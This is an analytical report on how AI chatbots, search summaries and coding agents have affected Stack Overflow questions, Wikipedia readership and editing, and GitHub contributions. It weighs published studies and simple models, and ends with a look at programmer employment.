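A loss of visitors from search engines could reduce questions, since many people arrive that way before posting. Stack Overflow told The Pragmatic Engineer that its search traffic had fallen by 14% in a year (*Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?*). Questions fell by 41% in 2023, more than the 14% expected if they had fallen in proportion to search traffic.

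Some of that 14% was probably due to AI as well, because people who ask a chatbot make fewer searches. The overlap has since grown with Google's AI-written summaries. PPC Land describes a randomized experiment with 1,065 people in which these summaries cut clicks to other websites by about 40%. Changes in search in recent years are therefore partly an effect of AI.

### The moderators' strike of 2023

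In June 2023, moderators and other volunteers across the Stack Exchange network stopped work in protest against the company. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied the dispute using 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviews with 14 users, moderators and former employees.

The volunteers' grievances predated ChatGPT. In 2019 the company removed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others resigned in response. The people Wu and colleagues interviewed described years of vague announcements and decisions made without consulting them. One former moderator thought the same dispute over AI would not have led to a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company.

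AI nevertheless prompted the dispute. Moderators were already struggling to remove the AI-written answers that newcomers posted to earn reputation. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people on suspicion of using AI. The next day it published a policy that differed from the private version. Volunteers were also angry that the company had stopped releasing the full archive for download while planning to charge for access to its data.

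Wu and colleagues recruited partly through a chat server that the strikers had set up, so their interviews probably overstate how widely other users shared these grievances. The published messages and the sequence of events still support their main conclusion, that AI triggered a conflict that earlier distrust had made likely.

The strike had little immediate effect on the number of questions. In hopeseekr's figures, the count fell by 4% from May to June 2023, the same as a year earlier. Some strikers left for good, and a few moved to Codidact, a non-profit site with a similar design that volunteers had begun building after the 2019 incident. Codidact has stayed small, and one of its founders told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

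A confounder can itself be partly an effect of AI, as the strike was. ChatGPT led to many poor answers, which led to the policy, the strike and the loss of some experienced volunteers. Subtracting the strike's effect as unrelated to AI therefore understates AI's total effect, but leaving it in counts some people who left in anger as people who got their answers from a chatbot. The total effect matters for the site's future, but only direct substitution is strong evidence of which work AI can do.

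### How a small loss can grow

When some askers switch to a chatbot, the volunteers who answer questions find less to do and visit the site less often. The remaining askers then wait longer or get no reply, and some of them leave too.

Suppose each 1% fall in questions makes the site worse by enough to drive away a further 0.5%. That 0.5% then costs the site another 0.25%, and so on. The series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 2, so the total fall is twice the direct one. For any feedback strength f below 1, with both falls measured in logarithms:

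total fall = direct fall ÷ (1 − f)

If f is 1 or more, the series has no limit and even a small loss ends in collapse.

By 2025 the count was 87% below the steeper of the two main projections. The table shows how large the direct shift to AI would have to be to produce this gap on its own.

| Feedback strength (f) | Direct shift needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 87% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 33% |

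With strong feedback, AI would have needed to draw away only a third of the questions. The value of f is unknown, but several findings suggest that it is above zero. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, studied a block that cut off many contributors to the Chinese Wikipedia. Those who still had access reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average, apparently because a smaller audience made the work less rewarding.

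Wachs and colleagues found a similar link on Stack Overflow, where people whose question received an upvote became 12.9% more likely to answer somebody else's. The effect was still present after twelve weeks, and much of it arose because the upvote made the question more visible, which brought in an answer. People who get help are more likely to give it, so a site with fewer answers will also gain fewer new volunteers.

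Answers declined faster than questions after ChatGPT's release. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports 22% fewer answers than in an equal period before the release, the largest drop among the post types it examined, and 26% fewer questions with an accepted answer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same imbalance in their comparison with other sites. Feedback would produce this imbalance, although Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written answers could have contributed.

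A site can also start losing experts without AI, which leaves it with fewer volunteers to spare when a chatbot arrives. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for programmers who work with that cryptocurrency, users with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The share of answered questions with an accepted answer had been falling since 2016.

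Social networks have collapsed in a similar way. *Cascading collapse of online social networks* (2017) traces the end of iWiW, a Hungarian network, to people who left out of boredom or for a better service, and whose friends then followed them. Stack Overflow's users mostly don't know each other, so a similar collapse there would have to come from people leaving because answers were missing rather than because their friends had left. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler, 2024) models a forum that becomes more useful as more people use it. In the model, everyone can end up worse off after a chatbot arrives, even though each person who switches to it gains at first.

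There is also evidence against strong feedback. *The Size Conundrum* (2017) found that on most Stack Exchange sites the number of answers per question fell as the site grew, because an additional user tends to ask more than they answer. If the same pattern held in reverse, people still asking questions on a shrinking site would get more answers per question. Stack Overflow also received fewer and fewer new questions for six years before ChatGPT without collapsing, which suggests that f was below 1 at that size, though f may have risen as the number of volunteers shrank.

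People who leave a platform because nobody answers may well take their next question to a chatbot, so this feedback can still lead to source substitution. But the drop in questions would then overstate how many AI could have drawn away from a site that still worked well.

### Which causes explain which decline

The growing archive of answered questions is the most likely main cause of the slow decline from 2016 to 2022, followed by strict moderation and then by users moving to chat groups and other forums. All three act gradually and started early enough to contribute. This ranking is a judgment, since nobody has separated their effects. Moderation ranks second mainly because the result of the upvote experiment was modest. The end of the pandemic peak explains only why the decline looks steeper when measured from 2020.

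AI is by far the strongest explanation for the steep decline after 2022. Its arrival fits the timing, it is best at answering the common, basic questions that fell most, and its use kept growing as the count fell. Feedback between askers and volunteers probably comes second, and the site's unfriendliness third, because it gave people a reason to switch to AI. Lost search traffic, the hiring slump and movement to other forums could each have made a small difference. The strike hardly shows in the count, and the changes in traffic measurement could not have affected it.

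Even generous allowances for the smaller causes leave most of the gap unexplained. If the steeper trend had continued, the hiring slump had removed a tenth of the remaining questions, and lost search traffic had removed another 14%, Stack Overflow would still have received about 630,000 questions in 2025, nearly six times the actual number.

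## Wikipedia: fewer human readers, and whether editing follows

A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot has no reason to post a question on Stack Overflow, so AI can reduce contributions there directly. Most Wikipedia visitors only read it, so if someone asks a chatbot when Mozart was born, Wikipedia loses a page view but probably not an edit.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, estimated in its draft annual plan of April 2026 that about 1.5 billion people read the site each month and about 273,000 edit it, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. Both numbers are rough. The reader figure is a count of devices, so a person with a phone and a laptop counts twice, and the editor figure includes a 10% allowance for people who edit without an account.

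Few Wikipedia readers edit, so AI could take away a large part of the site's audience before it had any visible effect on the articles. Losing readers would affect editing indirectly, because Wikipedia recruits new editors from its readers and existing editors write partly because they have an audience.

### Human readers and bots

In October 2025 the Foundation's Marshall Miller reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* that human page views had recently been about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Bot traffic had nearly hidden the decline. Around May 2025 the Foundation noticed a surge of seemingly human traffic, mostly from Brazil. It improved its bot detection, reclassified traffic from March to August 2025, and found that much of the surge came from bots built to avoid detection.

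Bots visit Wikipedia so often that small errors in detecting them can distort the count of human readers. Pew Research Center put bot page views at more than 88 billion in 2025. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026) reports 177 billion human views that year across Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bots therefore account for about a third of the total, close to the 35% in slides Wikimedia staff prepared for the IETF, an internet standards body. If the filters mistook one in ten bot views for human views one year and none the next, human readership would seem to fall by almost 5% even if nobody had left.

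The 8% fall may overstate the loss of human readers. The Foundation reported applying its new bot-detection rules only to 2025, so if similar bots were already visiting in 2024, part of the fall comes from better detection.

Page views can also fall without people learning less from the site. Wikipedia once added previews that show the start of an article when a reader hovers over a link, and page views dropped permanently because people no longer had to open the article.

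Miller attributed the 8% fall to AI, especially answers in search engines, and to younger people looking for information on social video platforms. Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, gives more weight to the change in habits and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". His long-run figures partly support him, because yearly page views fell by only 9% between 2016 and 2025 and the decline began before ChatGPT. But a fall of 8% in one year would be nearly as large as the fall over those nine years, so something probably changed recently.

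### New accounts and edits

Henner also reports that people created about 317,000 accounts a month in 2016 and 202,000 in 2025, a fall of 36%. Over the same period, edits rose 37%. He points out that edits per new user have doubled, and concludes that a shrinking group of volunteers is doing more of the work.

That ratio divides everyone's edits by the number of new accounts, so it would double even if new users edited as much as before. It doesn't show how many active editors there are or how the work is spread among them. Bots or people using AI may also have made some of the additional edits. The Foundation's plan supports Henner's worry more directly, saying that Wikipedia's most active administrators and other trusted users are not being replaced fast enough.

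New accounts fell four times as far as page views, so a smaller audience cannot be the main reason unless the readers who left were unusually likely to sign up. The shift to phones is a better explanation, because editing an article on a phone is awkward, and the Foundation is still trying to make it easier. According to Henner, mobile devices' share of traffic rose from 62% in 2016 to 74% in 2025. Given his page-view figures, this implies that desktop views fell 38%, from about 74 billion to 46 billion, which is very close to the fall in new accounts. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that new accounts could have fallen this far without AI.

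### Languages with and without ChatGPT

In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) tested whether ChatGPT affected activity across whole language editions. They chose six languages whose speakers could mostly use ChatGPT and six spoken mainly in countries where it was unavailable. For each language, they fitted a model to daily data from January 2021 to January 2024, allowing for the day of the week, the week of the year and a steady trend. They then measured how far activity after ChatGPT's release departed from what the model would otherwise predict.

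| ChatGPT available | Page views | ChatGPT unavailable | Page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +18% | Farsi | +30% |
| Italian | +15% | Vietnamese | +21% |
| Swedish | +10% | Uzbek | +20% |
| Urdu | +9% | Amharic | +15% |
| English | +8% | Tigrinya | +13% |
| Swahili | −8% | Russian | −6% |

Page views rose relative to the trend in ten of the twelve languages, but the rises were generally smaller where people could use ChatGPT. Reeves and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have limited growth there.

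In a simple average on a log scale, views rose about 8% in the languages where ChatGPT was available and 15% in those where it was not. Relative to their starting level, views therefore ended about 6% lower where it was available. But results vary so much among the six languages in each group that this gap is only about as large as its standard error, and it could easily be chance. Wars, elections and internet restrictions also affect views across a whole language, and Reeves and colleagues could not correct for them.

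The study found no consistent change in the number of edits or editors. It estimated that edits to English Wikipedia rose 5%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 21%. This rules out a collapse in English editing in the first year like the one Stack Overflow suffered later, but not a moderate decline.

### Articles that ChatGPT could imitate

In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) instead compared articles within the English edition. They expected ChatGPT to draw readers away from articles whose content it can reproduce, but not from others.

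Lyu and colleagues collected the 1,000 most-viewed pages of each month and kept the 2,206 created since January 2020. They gave each title to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and asked it to write an encyclopedia article. They then used software to score how close in meaning each generated article was to the real one. They called the higher-scoring half "similar" and used the other half as the control group in a difference-in-differences comparison covering the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after.

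Among articles no more than six months old, the similar ones lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. With the margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 15,000 to 43,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that estimate is compatible with no change. For articles more than ten months old, there was no clear effect on edits.

Lyu and colleagues think Reeves and colleagues missed the effect by combining all kinds of articles. A comparison within one edition can detect a loss on some pages that growth on others would hide in the total. It also avoids differences between countries. But it measures only the gap between similar and dissimilar articles, and here the gap opened mostly because activity on the dissimilar articles rose, while activity on the similar ones changed little. The study therefore can't show whether Wikipedia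 as a whole lost readers to ChatGPT.

The similarity score also has a problem. GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, and nearly all the articles in the six-month comparison appeared later, so the model could not have read them. A high score must mean either that the subject predated its article or that the model could predict the contents from the title, as it might for a sports season or a film sequel. Interest in such formulaic articles could have changed in 2023 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

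Both studies are weak evidence on editing. Lyu and colleagues' estimate for views is the firmest result in either study, but it covers new and very popular pages, which are a small part of Wikipedia.

### Chatbots and AI summaries in search

These studies end before Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. Google started testing them in March 2024 and made them available to all US users that May. They affect Wikipedia differently from a chatbot because they appear to people who were already searching the web and were about to see a link to Wikipedia. People choose to open ChatGPT, and may never see such a link there.

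People go on to other websites much less often from chatbots than from search engines. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) followed a US panel from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The difference per question is larger, because one ChatGPT session can contain many questions.

The simplest evidence on AI Overviews comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which found that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. The study makes no causal claim. Google may show AI Overviews mostly for questions with short answers, which would lead to fewer clicks even without an overview.

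Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this difficulty with the randomized experiment mentioned earlier. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 US desktop users of Chrome to install a browser extension for two weeks. One group saw Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, which few participants noticed. A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or found ways around it that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

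Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The reduction was 38% in the first draft and, according to PPC Land, 39.8% in the June revision. The two groups clicked equally often on searches without an AI Overview, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

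People in both groups made the same number of searches, so extra searches did not replace the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen also found no difference in satisfaction between the groups. Links inside the summaries received only about 8% of all clicks.

The experiment is the best available evidence that AI answers keep people from visiting websites. However, it covers only desktop users, and three quarters of Wikipedia's traffic comes from phones. Its results are also for all websites together, not Wikipedia alone.

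### The effect on Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied Wikipedia in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States months before it did in other countries, so English articles lost search visitors to these summaries earlier than the same articles in other languages. The researchers published two versions of the paper with very different results.

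The February 2026 version found that AI Overviews reduced views of English articles by about 15%. It used four other languages as controls and reported these average daily views per article.

| Language | Before AI Overviews | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −17% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −10% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −9% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −27% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −38% |

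English articles lost 242 views a day and those in other languages lost about 21 on average. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared these raw numbers and attributed the difference of 221 views, or 15% of the English level, to AI Overviews. But the other articles had far fewer views to begin with, and their combined views fell by about 14%, not much less than the percentage drop for English. Comparing percentages instead reduces the estimated effect from 15% to about 4%.

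The later version does compare percentages. It covers about half a million articles, uses German and French articles as controls, and counts visits from search engines rather than all page views. Over the thirteen months from December 2023, search visits to English articles fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. That is about 100 million fewer visits a month.

The new estimate is more believable but not especially secure. It remains statistically distinguishable from zero only if, without the launch, the languages would have diverged by less than about 40% of the largest change seen before it, or 35% for French. A comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.5%, three times as large, so the estimate depends heavily on which language is the control. Google disputes using search referrals as the measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*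 (Southern, 2026).

A 5% fall on Wikipedia is compatible with a 40% fall in the browser experiment. The experiment covers only searches that produced an AI Overview, while the Wikipedia estimate also includes searches without one and readers outside the United States. If half of the search visits to English Wikipedia came from Americans and a fifth of their searches produced a summary, a 40% cut on those searches would reduce total search visits by 4%. The effect has probably grown since 2024, because Google now shows the summaries in more countries and, judging by the experiment, on more searches.

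### The paradox of re-use

Wikipedia's content helps build the services that give people less reason to visit it. Wikipedians call this the paradox of re-use, and they worried about it before ChatGPT, when search engines began showing facts from Wikipedia beside their results. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the articles, and the volunteers want their work to spread, so by that standard a chatbot that repeats an article correctly is a success.

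AI summaries fit the paradox closely. Pew Research Center found that Wikipedia was among the three sites the summaries linked to most, and that they linked to it somewhat more often than ordinary search results did. Yet Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that Wikipedia received fewer visits overall, so visits through those links did not make up for the visits lost when readers stopped at the summary.

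The Foundation estimates that about 5 billion people use Wikipedia's content in some form, more than three times the number who read it on the site. This is closer to an assumption than a measurement. Google has about 90% of the search market, so the estimate counts 90% of all internet users. Henner is still probably right that Wikipedia's content reaches more people than ever, so a fall in page views is poor evidence that people are using its knowledge less.

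Wikipedia's readers see its appeals for donations, and some become editors after noticing an error and correcting it. People who read the same facts in a chatbot don't see the appeals or correct the articles. Wikipedia still pays for the servers, which are used heavily by bots that collect articles for AI companies and others. Bots account for 65% of its most expensive traffic. The Foundation sells large users faster and more reliable access to its content, and this income can replace some donations but doesn't bring in new editors.

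If losing editors eventually made the articles worse, AI answers based on them would get worse too. Nobody has yet observed that last step, and Henner himself says that article quality has risen.

### How long editors take to follow readers

Zhang and Zhu's study of the block of Chinese Wikipedia is still the best evidence that contributors respond to their audience. But the block suddenly removed a large part of the community, including fellow editors, while AI is removing readers gradually. An editor may not notice that an article has 8% fewer readers.

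Recruitment would respond sooner, but its effect on the total number of editors takes years to build up. Suppose a site has 100,000 editors, and each year 10% leave and 10,000 join. If readership falls permanently by 8% and recruitment falls by the same proportion, only 9,200 people join each year.

| Time after the fall in readership | Editors |
|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 |
| 1 year | 99,200 |
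| 5 years | 96,700 |
| 10 years | 94,800 |

After ten years the site would have lost only about 5% of its editors, because nearly as many people would join each year as leave. Casual editors come and go faster, so their number would adjust sooner. Lyu and colleagues likewise expect contributors to react more slowly than readers.

Readership and editing are therefore separate indicators, and one may change years before the other. AI may have affected Wikipedia's volunteers even though editing is stable in 2026, and the fall in readership does not show that they are about to leave. New accounts should give the earliest warning, if analysts count desktop and mobile users separately. If AI is discouraging people from contributing as well as reading, new accounts should fall faster than page views on the same kind of device.

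## Open-source software, where AI can add contributions

AI can also contribute to a platform, most visibly on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, code that anyone may read, use and change. When a coding agent writes a change and proposes it to a project, the number of contributions rises, the opposite of AI's effect on Stack Overflow.

### From an issue to a merge

A contribution often starts with an issue, such as a bug report. A contributor copies the project's repository (its files and their history), changes the code and saves the result as one or more commits. The contributor then opens a pull request to propose the change to the project. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reviews the change and either merges it into the official code or rejects it.

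A coding agent can do everything up to the pull request in minutes. It can also help review the change by running tests and pointing out likely mistakes. But a maintainer still has to decide whether the project wants it, whether to trust it, and who will look after it for years.

Suppose a small fix used to take a contributor four hours and a maintainer half an hour, and an AI agent cuts the contributor's part to ten minutes. A maintainer with five free hours a week can still review only ten pull requests, so submissions can rise from ten to fifty a week while the amount of accepted work stays the same.

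### GitHub's record year

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Developers and their agents made 34.3 billion commits in that time, up from 12.9 billion the year before, according to Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). Projects merged 1.3 billion pull requests, up from 402 million two years earlier. Growth was fastest at the end of the period. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports 7.38 billion commits in September alone, more than a fifth of the year's total.

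GitHub also counted the pull requests that began with an agent's first draft. The last two rows of the table follow from its figures.

| Pull requests | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by a detected agent | About 18 million | 110 million |
| Agents' share | 17% | More than 40% |
| Total | About 108 million | Under 275 million |
| No detected agent | About 90 million | Under 165 million |

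Pull requests without a detected agent may have risen by as much as 80% in six months. People are unlikely to have started working that much faster without AI. GitHub describes its figure for agent pull requests as a minimum, so some of these pull requests probably came from agents it did not recognise, and others from people using AI in less visible ways.

The 40% figure is good evidence of task substitution, because agents now draft changes that programmers would often have drafted. It counts first drafts rather than lines, so it does not mean that AI writes 40% of the code. GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, so they mix company work with volunteer work. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an outside count of public pull requests, found signs of an agent in 32.5% of its sample up to late September.

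Agents are much rarer in the software that other software relies on. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind the most-depended-on packages of reusable code. Commits that declared the use of AI rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk had found less than 1% in fifteen large projects, but he looked for two kinds of declaration instead of four. The gap between 5% and 40% is only a rough guide, because the first figure counts commits and the second counts pull requests, and contributors may not declare their use of AI. It still suggests that much of the boom is in newer or less important projects.

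GitHub interprets some of the growth as human cooperation. Its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that "outbound collaboration" grew by 16% in a single quarter. This is the number of code uploads and pull requests that developers in one economy send to public repositories in another. It counts pull requests from AI agents the same as those from people. Claw Times, relaying a report by The Information, says agents' pull requests rose from roughly 4 million in September 2025 to more than 17 million in March 2026. Some of the 16% growth may therefore come from agents.

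Many outsiders who want to check such claims take their counts from GH Archive, a public record of events on GitHub. ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub* says that since mid-2025 the feed has contained almost nothing but code uploads. Counts of comments or issues from the feed would therefore show public discussion collapsing that summer, even if people were posting as much as before.

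### Finding AI's share in the code

Coding agents often leave traces, such as a signature in the commit message or a settings file in the repository, but each agent leaves different ones. In a census of 180 million repositories, *The Invisible Agent Problem* (2026) found 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's agent Codex but only 843 of its commits. For Claude Code, it found 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. A researcher who counted only commits would conclude that hardly anyone used Codex. Searching for known bot accounts finds just 3.3% of Claude Code's commits.

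Traces also miss code that a person pasted from a chatbot. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI in the code itself. They took 4,000 human-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code), including a sample from 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the human and AI versions apart. Given one function of each kind, the classifier picks out the AI-written one about 96% of the time.

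Any such classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so Daniotti and colleagues corrected the share it flagged:

AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 34% of functions, and in tests it flags 90% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones. The AI share is then (34 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 30%.

The version published in Science, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024. According to heise online's *AI in software dev*, the shares in the other countries were 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The Chinese figure is less certain because many programmers there use Gitee, a rival platform.

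The correction depends on error rates that the researchers measured on their own test functions. Those rates may have changed if programmers picked up habits from AI, or if newer models write differently from the three OpenAI models in the training data. The researchers also ran the classifier only on functions where a commit changed more than 80% of the lines, which leaves out small repairs.

To estimate the effect on output, Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer with the same developer in other quarters:

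log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

The two effects control for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone. At the US level of AI use, the published estimate is 3.6% more commits per quarter, up from 2.4% in the preprint. Neither estimate is firm evidence that AI use caused the increase, because a developer may use AI more in a quarter when a new project gives them more to write. That would inflate the estimate, while errors in measuring each person's AI use probably bias it towards zero.

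The 3.6% gain in commits is small next to AI's 29% share of functions. If every AI-written function had been additional, developers would have produced about 41% more functions than without AI. Commits vary in size, so the 3.6% and 41% figures are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that AI mostly wrote functions that people would otherwise have written themselves. Commit counts barely reflected this substitution in 2024. They have since become more sensitive to AI use because agents make their own commits.

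The gains went to experienced developers. The Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, reports no significant benefit for people early in their careers, even though in the preprint newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for veterans. Bonabi and colleagues had found the reverse when Italy blocked ChatGPT. How heavily a group uses AI is therefore a poor guide to how much its output will rise.

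### What maintainers get in return

Many maintainers give their code away and profit indirectly. Users who read the documentation may buy a paid extra, hire the maintainer or help build the maintainer's reputation. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) model what happens when these users rely on an AI agent instead of reading the documentation. "Vibe coding" means building software by telling an AI system what one wants. The agent chooses and installs packages, and the user may never learn their names.

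In the model, a developer first pays to build a project and only then learns how good it is. Releasing it costs more, for documentation and upkeep, so the developer releases it only if enough people will use it. Each user picks one package and then decides whether to use it directly or through AI. If v is the share who go through AI, and only direct users bring any reward, then

reward per user = old reward × (1 − v)

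Suppose a million users each bring maintainers $1, and releasing a package costs $1,000. With the spread of quality that Koren and colleagues assume, the average released package earns twice its release cost, so the $1 million supports 500 packages. If 70% of users switch to AI, the remaining $300,000 supports 150.

AI also makes it easier to build new software from existing packages, which encourages developers to start projects. In the model, this benefit is too small to make up for the lost reward. The table applies the paper's formulas with its preferred values.

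| Users who go through AI | Projects built | Packages released | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −33% | −30% | −13% |
| 50% | −54% | −50% | −23% |
| 70% | −74% | −70% | −36% |

These are long-run results. If only developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects directly, the same 70% share leads to about 16% more projects and no change in the number released. Rising activity on GitHub therefore does not rule out a later decline.

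The evidence for the lost reward comes mainly from Tailwind CSS, a popular package for styling web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. This is only one business, and its revenue fell twice as much as its visits, which suggests that something besides lost visits hurt sales. AI may have become a substitute for what the company sold. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, since automated tests can install the same package many times a day.

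Nobody has measured v. Koren and colleagues cite the share of code that AI writes, but a programmer who lets AI write code may still read a package's documentation. Most respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey still look for answers there. No estimate exists of how easily users swap one open-source package for another, so Koren and colleagues use one from a study of video games.

Many maintainers also have an income that does not depend on visitors. A survey cited in the paper found that organisations contribute about $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly by paying employees to work on it. In the paper's model, if 70% of users go through AI and bring maintainers no reward, about 84% of maintainers' rewards would have to come from sources that do not depend on visitors to keep as many developers starting projects as before. Koren and colleagues judge that many parts of open source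 fall well short of this share.

The model's most questionable assumption is that AI doesn't change the cost of releasing and maintaining a package. In the example, if agents cut the cost of a release from $1,000 to $300 by writing the documentation and handling routine repairs, the remaining $300,000 would again support 500 packages. But agents also send maintainers more work to check, which raises the cost. The model's main prediction therefore depends on which effect is larger, and so far the evidence is mostly maintainers' complaints.

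### Low-quality submissions

Maintainers call careless machine-written contributions "AI slop". Koren and colleagues report that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, classed 20% of the security reports it received in 2025 as slop. Volunteers spent hours investigating faults that did not exist. The model predicts that AI will reduce the attention maintainers receive, but here AI brought them attention that took up their time and earned them nothing.

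In January 2026, the curl project stopped paying cash rewards for reports of real security faults. That same month, the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, had already banned AI-written contributions in April 2024. In February 2026, GitHub acknowledged a widening gap between the numbers of contributors and maintainers, according to Hiller (2026) in *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead*. GitHub has since added a way to limit pull requests, according to Xu (2026) in *2026年第一季度创新图谱更新*, a Chinese edition of the Innovation Graph post.

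Each response changes the counts differently. Ending a reward reduces the number of reports, including some genuine ones. When a project automatically closes outsiders' pull requests, the requests still count as opened but never as merged, so the project's acceptance rate falls even if the quality of the proposals has not changed. A ban gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, which makes declared use a worse measure of actual use. An analyst who saw merged work from outsiders fall at tldraw could easily mistake the effect of a new rule for a loss of interest among volunteers.

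### Separating people from machines

A total that combines human and machine contributions can rise while people contribute less. The table shows invented figures for one group of projects.

| Pull requests | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by people | 1,000 | 600 |
| Opened by agents | 0 | 900 |
| All opened | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Merged, from people | 500 | 300 |
| Merged, from agents | 0 | 180 |
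| All merged | 500 | 480 |

Activity is up 50%, accepted work is down 4%, and human contributions are down 40%. If the analyst's software failed to identify a third of the agents' pull requests as theirs, it would count those 300 as human, and the measured human decline would be 10% instead of 40%.

An indicator therefore needs separate figures for authorship, acceptance and discussion. On GitHub, these could be pull requests in which no AI agent was detected, merged changes in packages that other software depends on, and review comments written by people. Discussion needs its own figure because Jiang found that developers' output is less closely linked to their public exchanges than before. Authorship is the hardest to measure, since a person may heavily rewrite an agent's draft or submit AI-written code under their own name.

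Question sites have the same problem on a smaller scale. Stack Overflow's monthly count includes any AI-written questions, so people posted at most 969, and the decline in their questions is, if anything, steeper than the published decline. A single program posting 32 questions a day would double the count and look like a recovery. Accepted answers and replies from established users would help distinguish a real recovery from automated posting.

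Detection software is least reliable where AI-written text is rare. For example, Ma and colleagues' software flagged 3.6% of Stack Exchange answers. Assuming the software catches 70% of AI-written answers, the correction that Daniotti and colleagues used gives a true share of 5.1% if the software never flags a human answer, 2.4% if it wrongly flags 2% of them, and zero if it wrongly flags 3.6%.

When nobody knows the detection software's error rates, it is more useful to calculate how much undetected AI text would overturn a result. Ibrahim and Zaki did this for the first months after ChatGPT's release, and the same reasoning applies to the 24% relative rise they found in Reddit's advice communities by 2024–25. AI-written posts could account for the whole rise only if their share had grown about 19 percentage points more there than in the hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated 2 to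 3 points, so their software would have had to miss more than four in five AI-written posts. That seems unlikely for those years, but agents that can run accounts on their own have since become common, so a count of Reddit posts from 2026 would need a new check.

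## Whether fewer questions mean fewer jobs

AI probably caused most of the fall in Stack Overflow questions after 2022. But programmers ask those questions to help them produce working software, which is what employers pay for, and employers still need programmers who now get their answers from a chatbot.

### How faster answers could affect employment

The number of programmers that employers need depends on how much software people buy and how much each programmer produces. AI raises output per programmer, which reduces the need for programmers unless people buy more software as it gets cheaper. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If programmers' time is the only cost and buyers receive the whole saving, then

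employment after ÷ employment before = (output per programmer after ÷ before)^(elasticity − 1)

If a programmer spends half an hour of an eight-hour day looking for answers and a chatbot halves that time, she saves 15 minutes and her output rises by about 3%. If a coding agent instead takes over 40% of her work, she can produce as much as before in 60% of the time, so her output over a full day rises by two thirds.

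| Elasticity of demand | Employment if answers are faster | Employment if an agent does 40% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6% | −23% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | +3% | +67% |

Faster answers alone hardly change employment at any of these elasticities, so every programmer could switch from Stack Overflow to a chatbot with almost no effect on jobs. Task substitution can have a large effect, but its direction depends on how much more software people want. That demand is uncertain and probably differs between types of software, such as phone games and payroll systems.

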